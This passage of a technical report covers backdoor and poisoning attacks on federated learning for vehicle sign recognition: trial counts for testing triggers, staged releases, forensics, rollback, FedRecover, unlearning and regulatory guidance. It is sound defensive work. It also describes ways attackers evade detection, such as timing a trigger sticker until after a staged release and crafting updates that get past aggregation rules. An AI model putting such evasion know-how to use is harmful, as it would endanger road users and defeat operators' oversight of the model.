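If a trigger works in nine of ten independent trials, the observed rate is 90%, but the usual exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. At the lower limit, nine or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and at the upper limit, nine or fewer would. The rates reported for fluorescent ink on a road sign were all multiples of 10%. If each came from ten trials, the same interval applies to a reported 90%.

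Small tests are also poor at comparing defences. A trigger might work eight times out of ten without a defence and five times out of ten with it. If the defence had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still arise by chance about 35% of the time.

A test with no successes has limits too. If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no success in n independent trials is

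(1 − p)ⁿ

If a backdoor succeeds in 5% of trials, the chance of seeing no success is 5.1% after 58 trials and 4.8% after 59. Testers therefore need 59 trials without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If one trial succeeds, they need 93 in total. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need 299 without a success.

Even a rate just under 5% would allow almost 50 misreadings a day at a stop sign with a sticker that 1,000 vehicles pass.

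The 59 trials must also represent the conditions to which the claim applies. If testers choose times of day, distances and angles at random from those in real use, the result applies to the average over those conditions, and the trials could miss a trigger that works only at night from close up. To rule out a rate of 5% for each combination of three distances, three light levels and four angles, they would need 36 × 59 = 2,124 trials.

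A trial can be a single photograph or a complete training run, depending on the claim. Testers can use 59 photographs to show that one model rarely responds to the trigger, but not that the defence works in general, because the next training run may turn out differently. When Abad and colleagues repeated an experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. To claim that fewer than 5% of attacks get through, testers would need 59 complete training runs, each with its own clients and random choices. Few could do this for a large model, so they should at least report the number of runs and how much the results varied between them. Within each run, they can average the success rate over the final tenth of training, as Chen and colleagues do.

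Video frames do not solve the problem. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves less than half a metre between frames. The light, the sign and the dirt on the lens stay almost the same, so if the model misreads one frame, it will probably misread the next. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent trials in a set of videos:

effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

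Here N is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each video, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same video. Ten videos of 300 frames each contain 3,000 frames, which are equivalent to about 11 independent trials if ρ is 0.9 and about 20 if ρ is 0.5.

It is simpler to count each drive past the sign as one trial and to decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack. The criterion should be something the whole system does, such as failing to brake, because an error in one frame may not affect a vehicle that combines several frames before it acts.

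### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a small share of devices gets the new model first, and the operator extends the release if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many devices a bad model can reach, but it may not reveal a backdoor. Suppose 1% of the invented fleet, or 1,000 vehicles, gets a backdoored model. If 1,000 vehicles from the whole fleet pass the sign with the sticker each day, about ten of them will have the backdoored model. If the trigger works 80% of the time, those vehicles will misread the sign about eight times a day. But an attacker who expects a staged release can avoid causing these errors during it by waiting until it ends to put up the sticker.

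The operator can learn more by running the old and new models together on the trial vehicles and recording where they disagree. If 1,000 vehicles each read 100 signs a day and the models disagree on 0.5% of ordinary readings, they will disagree about 500 times a day across the road network, so eight disagreements at one stop sign would stand out. The comparison fails if the old model already has the same backdoor, so the operator should also keep a much older version or one trained outside the federation.

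Someone investigating a backdoor months later depends on what the operator stored at the time. For each round, the server can keep the global model, the list of participating clients, the filter's decisions and the version of the training program. If the model has 10 million four-byte parameters, one copy takes 40 megabytes, and 2,000 rounds take 80 gigabytes. Storing all 1,000 individual updates from every round would take 80 terabytes and create a privacy risk, and it would be impossible with secure aggregation.

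Investigators can sometimes identify an attacker from the lists of participants in each round, without the individual updates. Once they know the trigger, they can test it on the stored global models and look for rounds in which its success rate jumped. An honest vehicle has a one in 100 chance of taking part in a given round, so its chance of having taken part in three particular rounds is one in a million. Among 100,000 vehicles, investigators would expect only 0.1 honest ones on all three lists. If one vehicle caused three jumps, it would probably be the only one on all three lists. This method works best when the attacker enlarges its updates. A hundred malicious vehicles that each contribute a little would not cause visible jumps.

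Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is also less effective against a backdoor built slowly. In the simple averaging model used earlier, with honest training that removes only 0.01% of the backdoor per round, the fleet's backdoor reaches 26% of full strength after 300 rounds. Going back 100 rounds reduces it to 18%. To remove it, the operator would have to return to a version from before the malicious clients joined. Offline devices would keep the bad model until they reconnect, so the operator should track which version each device runs. The operator should also pause training until it has closed the attacker's route into the federation.

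### Recovery after poisoning

The most dependable way to recover is to retrain without the malicious clients, if the operator can identify them and the honest clients still have their data. Google's phones kept "Hey Google" recordings for at most 63 days, so Google could not repeat an older run with the same examples.

FedRecover tries to avoid most of that work. As Khan and colleagues explain, the server must have stored every client's update and every global model from the original training. After it removes the clients it considers malicious, it starts again and asks the others for real updates in the first rounds. It then estimates most later updates instead of requesting them:

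estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − original model)

H approximates how the client's update would change if the model changed. The server requests real updates at regular intervals, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and in the final rounds. Suppose there are 200 rounds, the first 20 and the last 10 use real updates, and there is a correction every 10 rounds in between. Clients would then have to train in at least 20 + 17 + 10 = 47 rounds.

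In the re-tests by Khan and colleagues, FedRecover raised accuracy on MNIST from 80% after an attack to 91%, close to the original 92%. It ended 11 points below the original accuracy on FEMNIST, a harder handwriting dataset, and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. FedRecover also depends on the server correctly identifying the malicious clients. When the server missed 30% of them and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones, accuracy recovered to only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

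Retraining may be better than FedRecover even for the same amount of work. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% when clients supplied real updates in a fifth of the rounds, while ordinary retraining with honest clients reached about 80% in the equivalent 40 rounds. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of stored updates for a simple digit recognition task. Khan and colleagues consider it unsuitable for cross-device federations because most clients take part too rarely to leave a useful history. It therefore best suits a group of hospitals, which can often retrain anyway.

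These tests measured accuracy on ordinary inputs after attacks meant to lower it, so they do not show whether FedRecover removes a backdoor.

Federated unlearning is a broader group of methods for removing a client's influence without full retraining. The simplest version subtracts the client's stored updates from the current model, but this can overcorrect if later training has already undone part of those updates. Suppose a malicious update raises a parameter from 2.00 to 2.10, and honest clients then bring it down to 2.06. Subtracting the malicious 0.10 gives 1.96, not 2.00, because the honest clients' correction is still in the model. Further training by honest clients can repair some of this error. Other versions ask the departing client to help erase its own data from the model, which suits an honest user who wants to leave but gives a malicious client no reason to cooperate.

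Whichever method the operator uses, it should test the recovered model over several more training rounds, using the trigger if it is known. The backdoor's success rate can drop and then rise again, as it did in the experiments with striped and green cars.

### Official guidance

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines the attacks and reviews the known countermeasures, but it does not set a standard that a defence must meet. It covers robust aggregation rules, clipping and differential privacy as defences against malicious updates. According to the taxonomy, attackers can design their updates to get past the aggregation rules, while clipping and differential privacy usually lower accuracy without stopping every attack. It also lists the lack of reliable benchmarks as a general problem, which is consistent with the reviews of published experiments.

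NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is closer to a checklist, although it is voluntary and not specific to federated learning. It recommends that organisations measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, document where the results may not apply, and evaluate security. After release, it recommends monitoring, a way to switch the system off, and plans for incidents and recovery. An operator could use the five tests above as evidence for the first of these recommendations, but would have to choose the number of trials and the acceptable success rate.

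The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires systems it classes as high-risk to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Road vehicles mostly fall under separate approval rules. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, whereas research on federated learning uses it to mean malicious updates from clients. A supplier could therefore document protection against model poisoning in the Act's sense without having tested its system against malicious clients.
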